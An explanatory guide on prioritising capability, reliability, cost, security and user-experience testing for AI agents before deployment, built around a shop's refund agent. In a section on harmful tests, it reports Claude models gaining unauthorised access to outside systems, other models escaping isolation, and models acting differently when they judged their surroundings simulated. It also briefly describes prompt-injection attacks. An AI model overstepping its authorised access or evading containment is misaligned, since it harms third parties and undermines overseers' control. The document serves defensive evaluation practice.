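# How to prioritise evaluation dimensions for AI agents before deployment

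## What is tested before an AI agent is released

An AI agent uses a language model to plan steps, use tools and act in an environment, whereas a chatbot only answers. Before releasing an agent, a team can test five broad properties, called evaluation dimensions: capability, reliability, performance, responsibility and user experience. Few teams can test all five to the same depth, so most have to choose what to test first, how far to take each test, and which results the agent must reach before real users depend on it.

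*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a language model together with the software that runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a database query, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Experts disagree about what counts as an agent. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop that some definitions are based on tool use while others require the system to keep learning. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a team that can write down every step in advance is building automation, while an agent is probably the right tool if the team can state only the goal and the limits.

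Take a shop's customer-service agent. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and acts. The shop could run it in three settings:

- Setting A: the agent drafts replies, and staff read and send them.
- Setting B: the agent replies to customers alone and can refund up to $50.
- Setting C: the agent can make a refund of any size and change account details, such as a customer's email address.

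All three settings could use the same model and prompts. They differ in deployment context, meaning the agent's task, users, data, permissions and human supervision. A mistake in setting A takes a staff member a minute to edit, provided they notice it. In setting C, the same mistake could give a stranger access to someone's account.

### Why testing an agent differs from testing a model

A team can test a language model by sending it a question and grading the answer. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this to examining an engine, and compares testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions.

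Part of the difference is that an agent takes many steps, and errors carry forward. If the shop's agent opens the wrong order at its second step, the customer gets the wrong refund even if every later step is correct. The agent's steps also change things, so someone at the shop has to recover a bad refund, whereas a customer can ignore a bad answer.

An agent's own account of a run is weak evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a benchmark on this principle, with 507 business tasks that include refunds and order changes. After each run, a program inspects the records. The run fails if a required change is missing or wrong,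 or if the agent made an extra one, such as editing an unrelated customer's order. Many failed runs ended cleanly after individually valid tool calls, so a team that read only the replies and tool calls would have missed these failures.

Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. An airline might not welcome that, but a grade of "fail" alone doesn't show that the agent found the customer a better option.

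A test result also applies to the whole system, not the model alone. Microsoft advises agent builders to test again whenever the model, the type of tools or the software that coordinates them changes. Even when nothing changes, the same request on the same data can succeed in one run and fail in the next, because language models normally generate text with some randomness.

### The five dimensions

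| Dimension | What it covers | Example metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the agent can do the task under ordinary conditions | Share of tasks that end in the correct state; share of steps with the right tool |
| Reliability | Whether it behaves the same way across repeated runs, reworded requests and faults, and signals when it is likely to fail | Share of tasks that succeed in every repeated run; success on reworded requests relative to the originals; share of tool faults from which it recovers |
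| Performance | Speed and running cost | Time to the complete reply; cost per successful task |
| Responsibility | Safety, security, privacy, fairness and obedience to law and policy | Share of runs in which it breaks no rule; share of attacks that succeed; gap in wrongly refused refunds between customer groups |
| User experience | Whether the people who use it find it clear, useful and worthy of the right amount of trust | Satisfaction rating; share of conversations in which the customer asks for a person; share of faulty drafts that staff catch |

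Capability is usually summarised as a success rate, which does little to show what needs fixing. Mohammadi and colleagues collect finer metrics for tool use, which separately measure whether the agent recognised that it needed a tool, picked the right one, and filled in the right values. If an agent refunds the correct customer the wrong amount, the team can focus on how it fills in values.

Cost is easy to understate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines cost per success as the total cost of all attempts, including failed attempts, recovery and human review, divided by the number that succeed. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 requests at 20 cents each and gets 80 right, and staff spend $4 of their time on each of the other 20. The total is $20 plus $80, so each success costs $1.25, about six times the 20 cents the model provider charges per request.

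User experience includes trust, but users can trust an agent too much. In setting A, staff may stop reading the drafts closely because the writing is fluent. The shop can measure this by adding faulty drafts to the queue and counting how many reach customers.

A single test run can provide evidence on several dimensions. Anthropic's sample test for a refund request checks that the ticket is closed and the refund exists, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the amount was at most $100, and that the reply showed empathy. It also records the time taken and the number of words processed. Deciding what to test first therefore involves choosing which results to examine closely and which extra cases to write, as well as choosing between separate tests.

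Evaluation dimensions overlap. If the agent refunds an order that the policy excludes, it has failed the task and broken a rule, and a team has to decide whether to count that under capability, responsibility or both. Published schemes also group the dimensions differently. Mohammadi and colleagues put speed and cost under "agent behavior", alongside task completion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) divides evaluation into cost, latency (the delay before a response), efficiency, assurance and reliability. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, lists user trust and behaviour over time beside task success.

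Most of the confusion comes from the words "performance" and "reliability". "Performance" often means overall quality, as it does in Microsoft's guidance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of surveyed practitioners ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, a category that included reliability. Definitions of "reliability" also vary. The same paper uses an engineering definition, the probability of failure-free operation for a given period in a given environment. An agent that wrongly refuses the same refund every time is unreliable by that definition, even though it is consistent across runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes a narrow form of safety. Anyone comparing two agents' "reliability scores" should first check the formulas behind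 them.

### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

Suppose the agent handles a particular refund request correctly in 90% of runs. Whether that is good depends on whether the shop needs the agent to succeed at least once in several attempts or every time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, introduced pass^k because pass@k, which came from code generation, did not suit customer service.

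If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the formulas are short:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs (p = 0.9), the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1^8, or 99.999999%. The chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Pass@8 is the relevant figure for a programmer who can generate eight solutions, test them all and keep one that works. The shop should care about pass^8, because eight customers with the same problem get one run each, and there is a 57% chance that the agent fails at least one of them.

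In practice nobody knows p, so a team estimates both metrics from n runs, of which c succeed. Yao and colleagues count combinations. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n; the estimates for one task are then

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. With ten runs and nine successes, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. Ten successes out of ten would have given 100%. The method is right on average, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows for pass@k, but one task with ten runs gives a very rough answer.

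Each run must also start from the same state. If the agent refunds an order in the first run and nobody resets the database, it faces a different task in the second, because the order has already been refunded. Li and colleagues therefore restore the original records before every attempt.

The 43% assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. If it instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its average success rate is still 90%, but its average pass^8 is also 90%. The average success rate doesn't show this difference, which matters to the shop because it can have staff handle the one kind of request that always fails, but can do much less about random failures.

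An agent may fail consistently on certain tasks or unpredictably across many, and current models show both patterns. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of their 507 tasks. Claude Opus 5, the best, succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on about 0.03% of them, so its failures must be heavily concentrated in certain tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded in 51.7% of single runs. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so its success on most tasks depended partly on chance.

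*Beyond Accuracy* cites the τ-bench result as a drop from 60% at pass@1 to 25% at "pass@8", but the 25% is a pass^8 figure. Pass@k can never fall as k rises, so a "pass@k" that falls with more runs is almost certainly a mislabelled pass^k.

### Why a team needs an order

A metric becomes useful for a release decision once the team sets a threshold, the value the metric must reach. For some metrics, a near miss may be acceptable if other results are strong. For a must-pass metric, the agent has to meet the threshold before release, whatever its other scores. In setting C, an obvious candidate is the share of impostors who get the agent to change someone else's account details, because no satisfaction rating makes up for a bad result there. The World Economic Forum builds its adoption process around minimum requirements of this kind, which a team must satisfy before moving from design to deployment.

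Depth of testing is the number of cases, repeated runs, altered conditions and attacks a team uses to test a dimension. These numbers multiply, so a hundred refund requests, each in five wordings with eight runs per wording, make 4,000 runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, or roughly $1.84 a run. At that rate, the shop's 4,000 runs would cost about $7,400 and would cover one version of the agent and mostly one dimension. A short refund conversation may well cost less than the average run on those benchmarks, but the shop pays again after every substantial change. For coding agents, *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over one benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and that development can take dozens of passes.

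Expert time is often scarcer than money. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the deployed agents they surveyed relied on people to check outputs, and some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling test data. Smaller companies have few resources for this work. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI product companies linked to one start-up accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and only five had dedicated testing staff. The sample is small and narrow, but the typical company is probably no better equipped.

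Improving an agent on one dimension can make it worse on another. The agent could look up the policy twice and have a second model review each refund, which would probably catch some errors but would make it slower and more expensive. Tabassi and colleagues warn that accuracy scores can hide this trade-off, because developers can often raise them by letting the model process more text per task. How much the delay matters depends on the setting. Two-thirds of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and many teams used the extra time to favour correctness over speed. The shop could do the same in setting A, where drafts can wait in a queue, but delay matters more in setting B, where a customer is watching the screen. Security and user experience can conflict too, since a stricter identity check keeps out more impostors but also annoys more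 honest customers. A team that has not decided which dimension takes priority will make these trade-offs without deliberately choosing them.

The order of tests also matters because an agent that fails a must-pass metric has to be changed, and results from the old version may not hold for the new one. Suppose a security test costs $500 and has a 30% chance of blocking release, and a user study costs $10,000 and has a 10% chance. A team that runs the security test first, and stops if the agent fails, expects to spend $500 plus 70% of $10,000, or $7,500. In the reverse order, it expects to spend $10,450. When the chances of failure are independent, the cheapest plan is to start with the test that has the highest chance of failure per dollar. But a team seldom knows those chances before it tests, and cost is not the only consideration.

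There are four main approaches to deciding what to test first. A team can start by checking that the agent can do the task at all before testing anything else. It can start by assigning the deployment context a risk class, based on the harm a failure could do, and use that class to decide which tests to run and how deeply. It can start by setting a target for how often the agent must be right, and have people review the cases in which the agent falls short. Or it can run a short set of must-pass tests, release the agent to a few users or with few permissions, and use what it learns from the release to decide what to test next and when to widen access.

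## Testing capability first

No team will release an agent that cannot do its task, however safe it is, so testing capability first avoids paying for security tests and user studies on agents that would be rejected anyway. Test results from an incapable agent can also be misleading. For example, an agent that cannot issue refunds will never be tricked into issuing a fraudulent one, but this doesn't show how a working version would respond to the same trick.

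### The MLCommons ladder

The fullest statement of this view comes from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks. In 2025 it asked companies and researchers to work out which evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. Later that year, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposed a series of levels that an agent climbs in order. The agent climbs them separately for each task, so it could be at a high level for airline bookings and a low one for car sales.

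Agents could take on thousands of tasks, and each task would need its own tests for each property. One proposal for managing this scale is to build the tests for a level only once some agent has reached the level below.

| Level | Question | A failure, for an airline's booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | Does research suggest that agents may be able to do the task? | Agents score badly on research benchmarks, or no benchmark exists |
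| R1 Capable | Can the agent do the task in ordinary circumstances? | It books Paris when the customer asked for London |
| R2 Bounded | Does it keep to the tasks it supports? | It tries to book concert tickets |
| R3a Confidential | Does it protect confidential information? | It puts a customer on his ex-girlfriend's flight, though he never named the flight |
| R3b Controlled | Does it act at the user's direction? | It charges a stored card without asking |
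| R3c Robust | Does it handle unusual circumstances? | It books Portland, Oregon, without asking whether the customer meant Portland, Maine |
| R4 Secure | Does it resist attack? | A customer tells it to ignore its instructions, and it sells a first-class ticket for $1 |
| R5 Reliable | Is it consistent and helpful? | It upgrades men at four times the rate of women |

R0 relies on benchmarks that researchers built for other purposes, and McGregor and colleagues treat low scores on these as much stronger evidence than high ones. If no agent can pass an airline benchmark, agents are not ready to book flights, but a high score may only show that developers tuned the agent to the benchmark. R1 therefore checks the result independently, with a benchmark built to inform real decisions. MLCommons illustrates the difference with invented scores for agents that manage a corner shop's stock. An agent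 trained heavily on the research benchmark scores 95% at R0 and 54% at R1.

R2 comes next because a claim about an agent's reliability applies only to the tasks someone has tested. If a customer can talk the shop's agent into giving legal advice, testers can't judge that advice by the agent's good record on refunds. Setting a boundary on what the agent will do also reduces the work at later levels, since testers no longer have to cover everything it might do.

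Testers can work on the three parts of R3 at the same time, and a deployer may be able to do without one of them. For example, an agent that leaks information can still be useful if it has no access to secrets. Each part justifies a different step: giving the agent privileged information (R3a), letting it act where mistakes do more harm (R3b), or using it in difficult conditions (R3c).

Security testing comes almost last. An agent that leaks data, goes beyond its task or fails in unusual situations is unlikely to withstand an attacker, so testers can reject it before running simulated attacks. Security tests also tend to look for the same violations as the earlier tests, so their designers can build on that work.

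R5 covers the rest, including truthful explanations, equal treatment of customers and predictable behaviour. An agent that reaches R5 has passed everything, so "reliable" here means much more than consistency across runs. None of the ladder's principles covers speed or running cost.

Testing capability first can avoid many tests when most agents fail early. In MLCommons' invented example, three of the four agents fail at R1 and the fourth scores only 23% for robustness, so testers skip 20 of the 32 possible tests.

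The order of testing does not change the level an agent needs before release. McGregor and colleagues describe R4 as the level at which a deployer would be willing to expose an agent to people who may attack it. In setting B, the shop's agent talks to anyone who opens the chat window, so on that description it needs R4 before release, however late the shop runs the test. McGregor and colleagues wrote the first version mainly for low-stakes agents, such as customer-service agents whose actions the company can reverse or compensate for. That fits setting B better than setting C, where a stranger could take over an account.

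### Results so far

McGregor and colleagues applied R0 to four tasks, using scores from public leaderboards. The airline and retail tasks come from τ-bench. In the airline task, an agent books, changes and refunds flights using a database of 2,000 reservations. In the retail task, it cancels, changes and returns orders under rules such as a limit of one return or modification per order. In the third task, phone support, the agent has to use its own tools and also guide a simulated customer through settings on the customer's phone. In the fourth, it runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying daily fees.

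McGregor and colleagues concluded that no agent was ready for R1 in the airline, retail or phone tasks. Agents may have been ready in the vending machine task, but McGregor and colleagues wanted to look more closely before deciding.

The choice of metric probably explains part of this difference. For the first three tasks, they used pass^4, which requires success in all four runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every run scores 66%, and it would need a 97.4% chance to score 90%. For vending machines, they used profit as a percentage of $10,000, a target they call arbitrary. The best models beat a human baseline in some runs, but their results varied enormously between runs, and a small misunderstanding about a delivery could start a long decline in a model's performance. A metric that required four good runs would probably have made them look less ready.

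The ladder's lowest level already includes a test of consistency, even though predictability appears as a principle only at R5. McGregor and colleagues give no numerical threshold for moving from R0 to R1 and leave the decision to judgement, so a team that uses the ladder has to set its own threshold. The shop might accept a far lower success rate in setting A, where staff edit every draft, than in setting C.

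No agent had moved beyond R0 when the ladder was published, and its designers knew of no benchmark rigorous enough for the higher levels. The order from R1 to R5 is therefore a reasoned proposal with no track record. Nobody has shown that agents that move up through its levels cause fewer problems in use, or that testing in this order costs less.

Version 0.1 still appears to be the only version of the ladder. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a rival scheme published in October, describes the ladder as a prototype. The ladder's findings date from December 2025, before the release of today's leading models, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do. But consistency probably remains an obstacle, since even the best model in Li and colleagues' tests succeeded on every attempt at fewer than half of the tasks.

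Even an up-to-date ladder result would not settle the shop's decision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors include MLCommons staff, treats a ladder result as an input to a bank's own assessment and "never a substitute for one". The ladder tests a product, while the risk depends on the tools, credentials and controls the bank gives that product. Similarly, a vendor's R1 result for retail customer service would help the shop choose between vendors, but would not show whether the agent follows the shop's own refund policy.

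### The cheapest order of tests

Much of the ladder's saving comes from benchmarks that MLCommons does not have to build. A single organisation saves less this way because it needs all its tests to release the agent. It can still save on running them by starting with the test with the highest chance of failure per dollar, a rule from operations research.

Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, traces the problem to Price, who stated it in 1959 for the inspection of goods. An inspector puts an item through a series of tests and rejects it at the first failure. If test 1 costs C₁ and a share R₁ of items fail it, and so on for the other tests, the expected cost per item is

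C = C₁ + (1 − R₁)C₂ + (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)C₃ + …

because the inspector pays for a test only when the item has passed all the earlier ones. Price's method was to calculate this for every possible order, which for eight tests means 40,320 calculations. Mitten then proved that the failure-per-dollar rule finds the cheapest order directly. To apply it, divide each test's cost by its chance of failure, and run the tests in rising order of the result. The ratio is the average price of catching one failure.

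Comparing two neighbouring tests, i and j, shows why the rule works. Running i first costs Cᵢ + (1 − Rᵢ)Cⱼ, and running j first costs Cⱼ + (1 − Rⱼ)Cᵢ. The first sum is smaller when RⱼCᵢ < RᵢCⱼ, that is, when Cᵢ/Rᵢ < Cⱼ/Rⱼ. Swapping the two tests doesn't affect the cost of the other tests, since the same share of items survives the pair in either order. Any sequence that breaks the rule therefore contains a neighbouring pair that the inspector could swap to save money.

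Suppose the shop's capability test costs $1,000 and 40% of candidate agents fail it, while a security test by outside experts costs $10,000 and 50% fail it. Dividing each test's cost by its failure rate gives $2,500 for capability and $20,000 for security, so the capability test goes first. The expected cost is then $7,000 per candidate, against $10,500 with security first.

The rule does not always put capability testing first. A permission check compares what the agent's credentials allow with what the shop's policy allows. In setting B, for example, the policy might cap refunds at $50 while the payment account accepts any amount. If the check costs $200 and 20% of agents fail it, its ratio is $1,000, and it should come before the other two tests.

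| Order | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Permissions, capability, security | $5,800 |
| Capability, permissions, security | $5,920 |
| Capability, security, permissions | $7,060 |
| Permissions, security, capability | $8,600 |
| Security, permissions, capability | $10,500 |
| Security, capability, permissions | $10,560 |

Adding the permission check at the start cuts the expected cost from $7,000 to $5,800, even though the shop now has three tests instead of two. Most of the benefit comes from leaving the expensive test until last. Swapping the two cheap tests changes the total by only $120, so a team with rough guesses about its failure rates can still get close to the lowest expected cost.

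Permission checks take little effort, partly because nobody has to run the agent. The lowest level of assurance that Hsu and colleagues propose requires only reading a bank's documents and settings. This would reveal, for example, that a policy specifies read-only access while the agent's credential also allows writing. Naik and colleagues use seven levels to rate engineering safeguards, such as limits on how long an agent can run and controls on consequential actions. An agent can earn the first two levels on documentation and code alone, but higher levels require evidence from runs that the safety behaviours work.

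Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agent projects. Seventeen reached level one and one reached level two. For the other 12, the language models used as judges lacked the files needed for a decision. The team revised the rules after seeing early results and has not yet validated the levels, so the results should not be treated as a judgement of the projects. They suggest that reading code is a useful first filter but can leave many cases undecided.

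The rule also implies that the case for testing capability first weakens as agents improve. If better models cut the failure rate on the shop's capability test from 40% to 4%, that test's ratio rises to $25,000, and the security test should come before it. Capability tests may already be losing their value as a filter on some tasks, while other weaknesses persist. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

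Mitten's rule assumes that an agent's results on different tests are independent, which is rarely true of agents. A model that handles ordinary refunds badly will probably handle unusual ones badly too, so a robustness test that follows a capability test will catch fewer agents than it would alone. A team should therefore estimate each test's failure rate among agents that have passed the earlier tests.

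### When a security flaw forces a redesign

Teams usually repair an agent that fails a test and then test it again. Testing security late therefore looks risky, because fixing a flaw found at R4 may change an agent that has already passed every lower level. If the shop discovered that instructions hidden in a customer's message could trigger a refund, it might have to separate the part of the system that reads messages from the part that makes payments, then repeat its earlier tests.

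*The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, extends the original problem to items that can go back for rework. In a simple version of this calculation, testing capability first is still cheaper for the shop. Suppose every repair works, but the team must then repeat any test the agent had already passed. With capability first, there is a 50% chance that the agent fails security and the shop must repeat the $1,000 capability test, which adds $500 on average. With security first, there is a 40% chance that the agent fails capability and the shop must repeat the $10,000 security test, which adds $4,000 on average. The difference is $3,500, the same as when a failure ended the process.

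The objection is stronger once the shop counts engineering work as well as tests. If discovering a security flaw late wastes an extra $7,000 of work, a 50% chance of that cancels the $3,500 advantage. A redesign could easily waste more, since a few weeks of a developer's time can cost that much. Security testing should come earlier when fixing a failure is likely to change the agent's basic structure, and can wait when the likely fix is small, such as a lower refund limit.

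Most teams would do better to split security testing. Suppose the shop assembles a set of well-known attacks for $500, and 30% of agents fail it. The ratio of cost to failure rate is about $1,670, so this test belongs before the capability test, while the $10,000 test by outside experts stays at the end. A pass on the early test would mean little, because an incapable agent may resist attacks by accident, but a failure would be a reason to rethink the design before building further. The ladder gives each property a single place in the order, but Mitten's rule applies to individual tests, so the cost argument doesn't require running all the security tests together.

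A deployer can also reduce the damage an attacker could do. McGregor and colleagues imagine a car dealer's sales agent that is capable, bounded and controlled but may reveal the lowest price the dealer would accept. They suggest that dealers who know this could decide on a trial before anyone has tested the agent's security. Their inspiration was a real Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a car for $1, which they also cite as an example of an attack under R4. The imagined trial is tolerable mainly because a manager must approve every sale. If the agent could complete sales alone, the dealer would need the security result before the trial. Hsu and colleagues include this kind of condition in their scheme, where a failed safety requirement blocks approval even if the agent's average task performance is high.

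### When the test itself does harm

A capability test can hurt people outside the test if the agent has working tools. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards used in the released versions.

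Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also faults the models for tending to discount evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing the task despite the possible harm. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything. A refund test is far less dangerous than a hacking exercise, but the shop could make a similar mistake by connecting its test agent to the real payment system, where every wrong refund would pay out real money.

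Evaluators can test the agent with a copy of the order database and a simulated payment system, after checking that it cannot reach anything else. Mitten's rule can put this check too late. If the check costs $200 and finds a fault only 2% of the time, its ratio of cost to probability of finding a fault is $10,000, so the rule puts it after the $1,000 capability test. But the rule counts only the cost of running tests. If a faulty environment would lead to $50,000 of damage, skipping the check costs $1,000 on average, five times the cost of running it. A check that makes later tests safe has to come before them, even if it rarely finds a problem.

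The incidents also show a weakness in placing R2 after R1. The models went outside their task during a capability test, which a team following the ladder would run before testing whether they stayed within it. The team therefore needs to set software limits on the agent's tools before the first capability run. It can test later whether the agent would respect those limits if the software didn't enforce them.

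Isolation can fail, and some testers choose not to use it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Harm can also go unnoticed for months. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment happened in January 2026 but was found only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. A team that gives an agent working tools should monitor its outgoing connections during the test, so that someone can stop it.

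Isolated tests are less realistic. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, newer models took harmful actions less often, and when they did, they had always first stated that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to real systems. The shop has a milder form of this problem, because its agent may behave differently with invented customers and a simulated payment system. Good results in that test are a reason to let the agent draft replies for staff in setting A, but weaker evidence that it can handle refunds alone.

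## Classifying the risk of a deployment

The MLCommons ladder rates an agent for a task, so the shop's agent would get the same rating in settings A, B and C, even though a failure is far more serious in C than in A. This is the main reason to start with the deployment context instead and use its risk class to guide testing.

The World Economic Forum argues in its 2026 playbook that the same agent can carry very different risks depending on whether it can send messages outside the organisation, change records, export data or trigger payments. It also links many real failures to poor integration, poor workflow design and loosely defined authority, which a test of the model alone would miss. The Forum gives no figures to support this, but part of the argument is clear without them, since an agent with no access to the payment system can't issue an incorrect refund.

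### Describing the deployment

A team needs to describe a deployment before ranking it. In November 2025 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini published a white paper that classifies agents for this purpose. Larsen lists the paper's seven dimensions, which describe an agent and its surroundings. They are separate from the five evaluation dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | The shop's agent |
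|---|---|---|
| Function | What task does it perform? | Handles refund requests |
| Role | Is it a specialist or a generalist? | Specialist |
| Predictability | Does the same input always give the same result? | No |
| Autonomy | How far can it plan, decide and act alone? | Low in A, where staff send every reply; high in B and C |
| Authority | What permissions does it have? | Reads orders in A; refunds up to $50 in B; makes any refund and changes accounts in C |
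| Use case | In which domain or workflow does it run? | Retail customer service |
| Environment | How simple or complex are its surroundings? | Messages from strangers in all three, with staff between agent and customer in A |

Autonomy and authority are easy to confuse. Larsen rates a robot vacuum cleaner as medium in autonomy and low in authority, because it finds its own way around the room but can only clean. A personal digital assistant needs much more scrutiny because it may reach several systems, read sensitive data and act on its owner's behalf.

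Larsen argues that autonomy and authority are design choices rather than fixed properties of a system. The shop can't easily make a language model predictable, but it can decide whether staff approve replies and how large a refund the payment system accepts. Classification can therefore change the design as well as the test plan. If setting C needs more testing than the shop can do, the shop can lower the refund limit or remove the agent's access to account details.

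A limit should count towards the classification only if something enforces it. The team should therefore run the permission check first and base the classification on what the agent's credentials allow, regardless of the shop's policy.

The seven dimensions don't determine a risk class by themselves. In its playbook, the Forum advises organisations to align their agent risk tiers with the risk categories they already use. This is sensible for a bank but little help to a shop that has no such categories.

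### Impact and likelihood

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a more detailed list of what makes a deployment risky. Singapore's digital ministry announced the framework on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), and IMDA updated it to version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework treats risk as a combination of impact, meaning how bad a failure would be, and likelihood.

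Five factors affect impact:

- how much error the domain tolerates
- whether the agent can see sensitive data, especially if it also has lasting memory
- whether it can reach external systems
- how wide a range of actions it can take, and whether it can change data or only read it
- whether someone can reverse those actions

Another five affect likelihood:

- how much the agent decides for itself
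- how complex the task is
- how exposed the agent is to outside systems and untrusted data
- whether an outside company provides or operates it
- how complex the whole system is

The May revision added the last two. Access to external systems appears in both lists because the agent can leak data to an external system, and an external system can feed the agent malicious instructions.

Separating impact from likelihood helps a team see which one a safeguard reduces. A $50 limit on refunds reduces only the impact of a mistake, while a fixed procedure for checking the order before paying reduces only the likelihood.

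The likelihood of failure is difficult to use before testing, because it is largely what the tests will measure. If the shop assigns a low class because it expects few mistakes, it may run too few tests to discover that it was wrong. The first classification should therefore depend mostly on impact. Exposure to attack is a partial exception, since the team can study it from the design. IMDA recommends threat modelling (writing out the ways an attacker could compromise the system) and taint tracing (following untrusted data through it). In setting B, these methods would show that a stranger's message can influence a payment with no person in between.

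IMDA leaves organisations to weigh these factors themselves. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that the Singapore framework does not sort systems into risk levels, whereas the EU AI Act classifies them as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. Two teams could consider the same ten factors and reach different conclusions about the same agent.

### The TrustX ARC method

Two schemes abbreviated ARC offer more structure. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk & Capability framework from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. It traces risk to an agent's components, design and capabilities, and links each source to specific risks and technical controls. "Capability" here means a kind of action the agent can take, such as running code or modifying files, rather than how well it does its task.

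The other ARC, the Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), produces an overall risk class. A team chooses one of five autonomy levels for the agent, from level 1, where the user directs every action, to level 5, where the user can only watch. The team also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority, the sensitivity of its data, the reversibility of its actions and its "blast radius", or the scale of the harm it could do.

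The team then calculates the average of the twelve scores and applies three rules:

- Low: every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Medium: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- High: any score is 3, or the autonomy level is 5.

Liu and colleagues designed these rules so that low scores could not cancel out a serious risk. One of their examples is a decision-support system that averages 1.42 but scores 3 for data sensitivity because it may handle clinical or financial records. The rules put it in the high-risk class despite its low average.

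The average never helps separate medium from low, although Liu and colleagues say it does. An agent whose highest score is 3 is high risk and one whose highest score is 2 is medium risk, whatever the average. If the highest score is 1, all twelve scores are 1, so the average is 1, which is below the 1.5 threshold, and the agent is low risk.

The autonomy level almost never changes an agent's risk class either, so in practice the class is the highest of the twelve scores. Levels 3 and 4 are supposed to raise an agent to medium when its scores are on the border between low and medium, but no agent is on that border, because a single score of 2 makes it medium and without one all its scores are 1. Level 5 makes an agent high risk, but an agent that people can only watch would normally score 3 on the autonomy dimension, which already makes it high risk.

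This makes the high class very broad. Of the 531,441 (3¹²) possible sets of scores, one is low, 4,095 are medium and 527,345, about 99%, are high. Real agents don't have random scores, so this doesn't mean that 99% of them are high-risk. But of Liu and colleagues' seven typical agents, four are high, three are medium and none is low. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is medium, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code.

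Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rules are too strict, and mention voice technology in Britain's National Health Service as a high-risk tool that proved valuable. They reply that flagging a serious risk early gives developers time to build safeguards. This is a good reason to flag risks, but it doesn't help a team with several high-risk agents decide which to test most thoroughly.

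### Classifying the shop's agent

The scores below assume that the agent remembers each conversation until it ends, that refunds go through the shop's own systems, and that nobody watches conversations live in settings B and C.

| Dimension | A | B | C | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 3 | Staff approve everything in A; nobody supervises live in B or C |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | 1 | Each decision concerns one customer |
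| Temporal coupling | 1 | 2 | 2 | An early error can carry through to a payment in B and C |
| Action authority | 1 | 2 | 3 | Advice only in A; limited refunds in B; any refund in C |
| System reach | 2 | 2 | 2 | Several internal systems |
| Blast radius | 1 | 3 | 3 | Public-facing in B and C |
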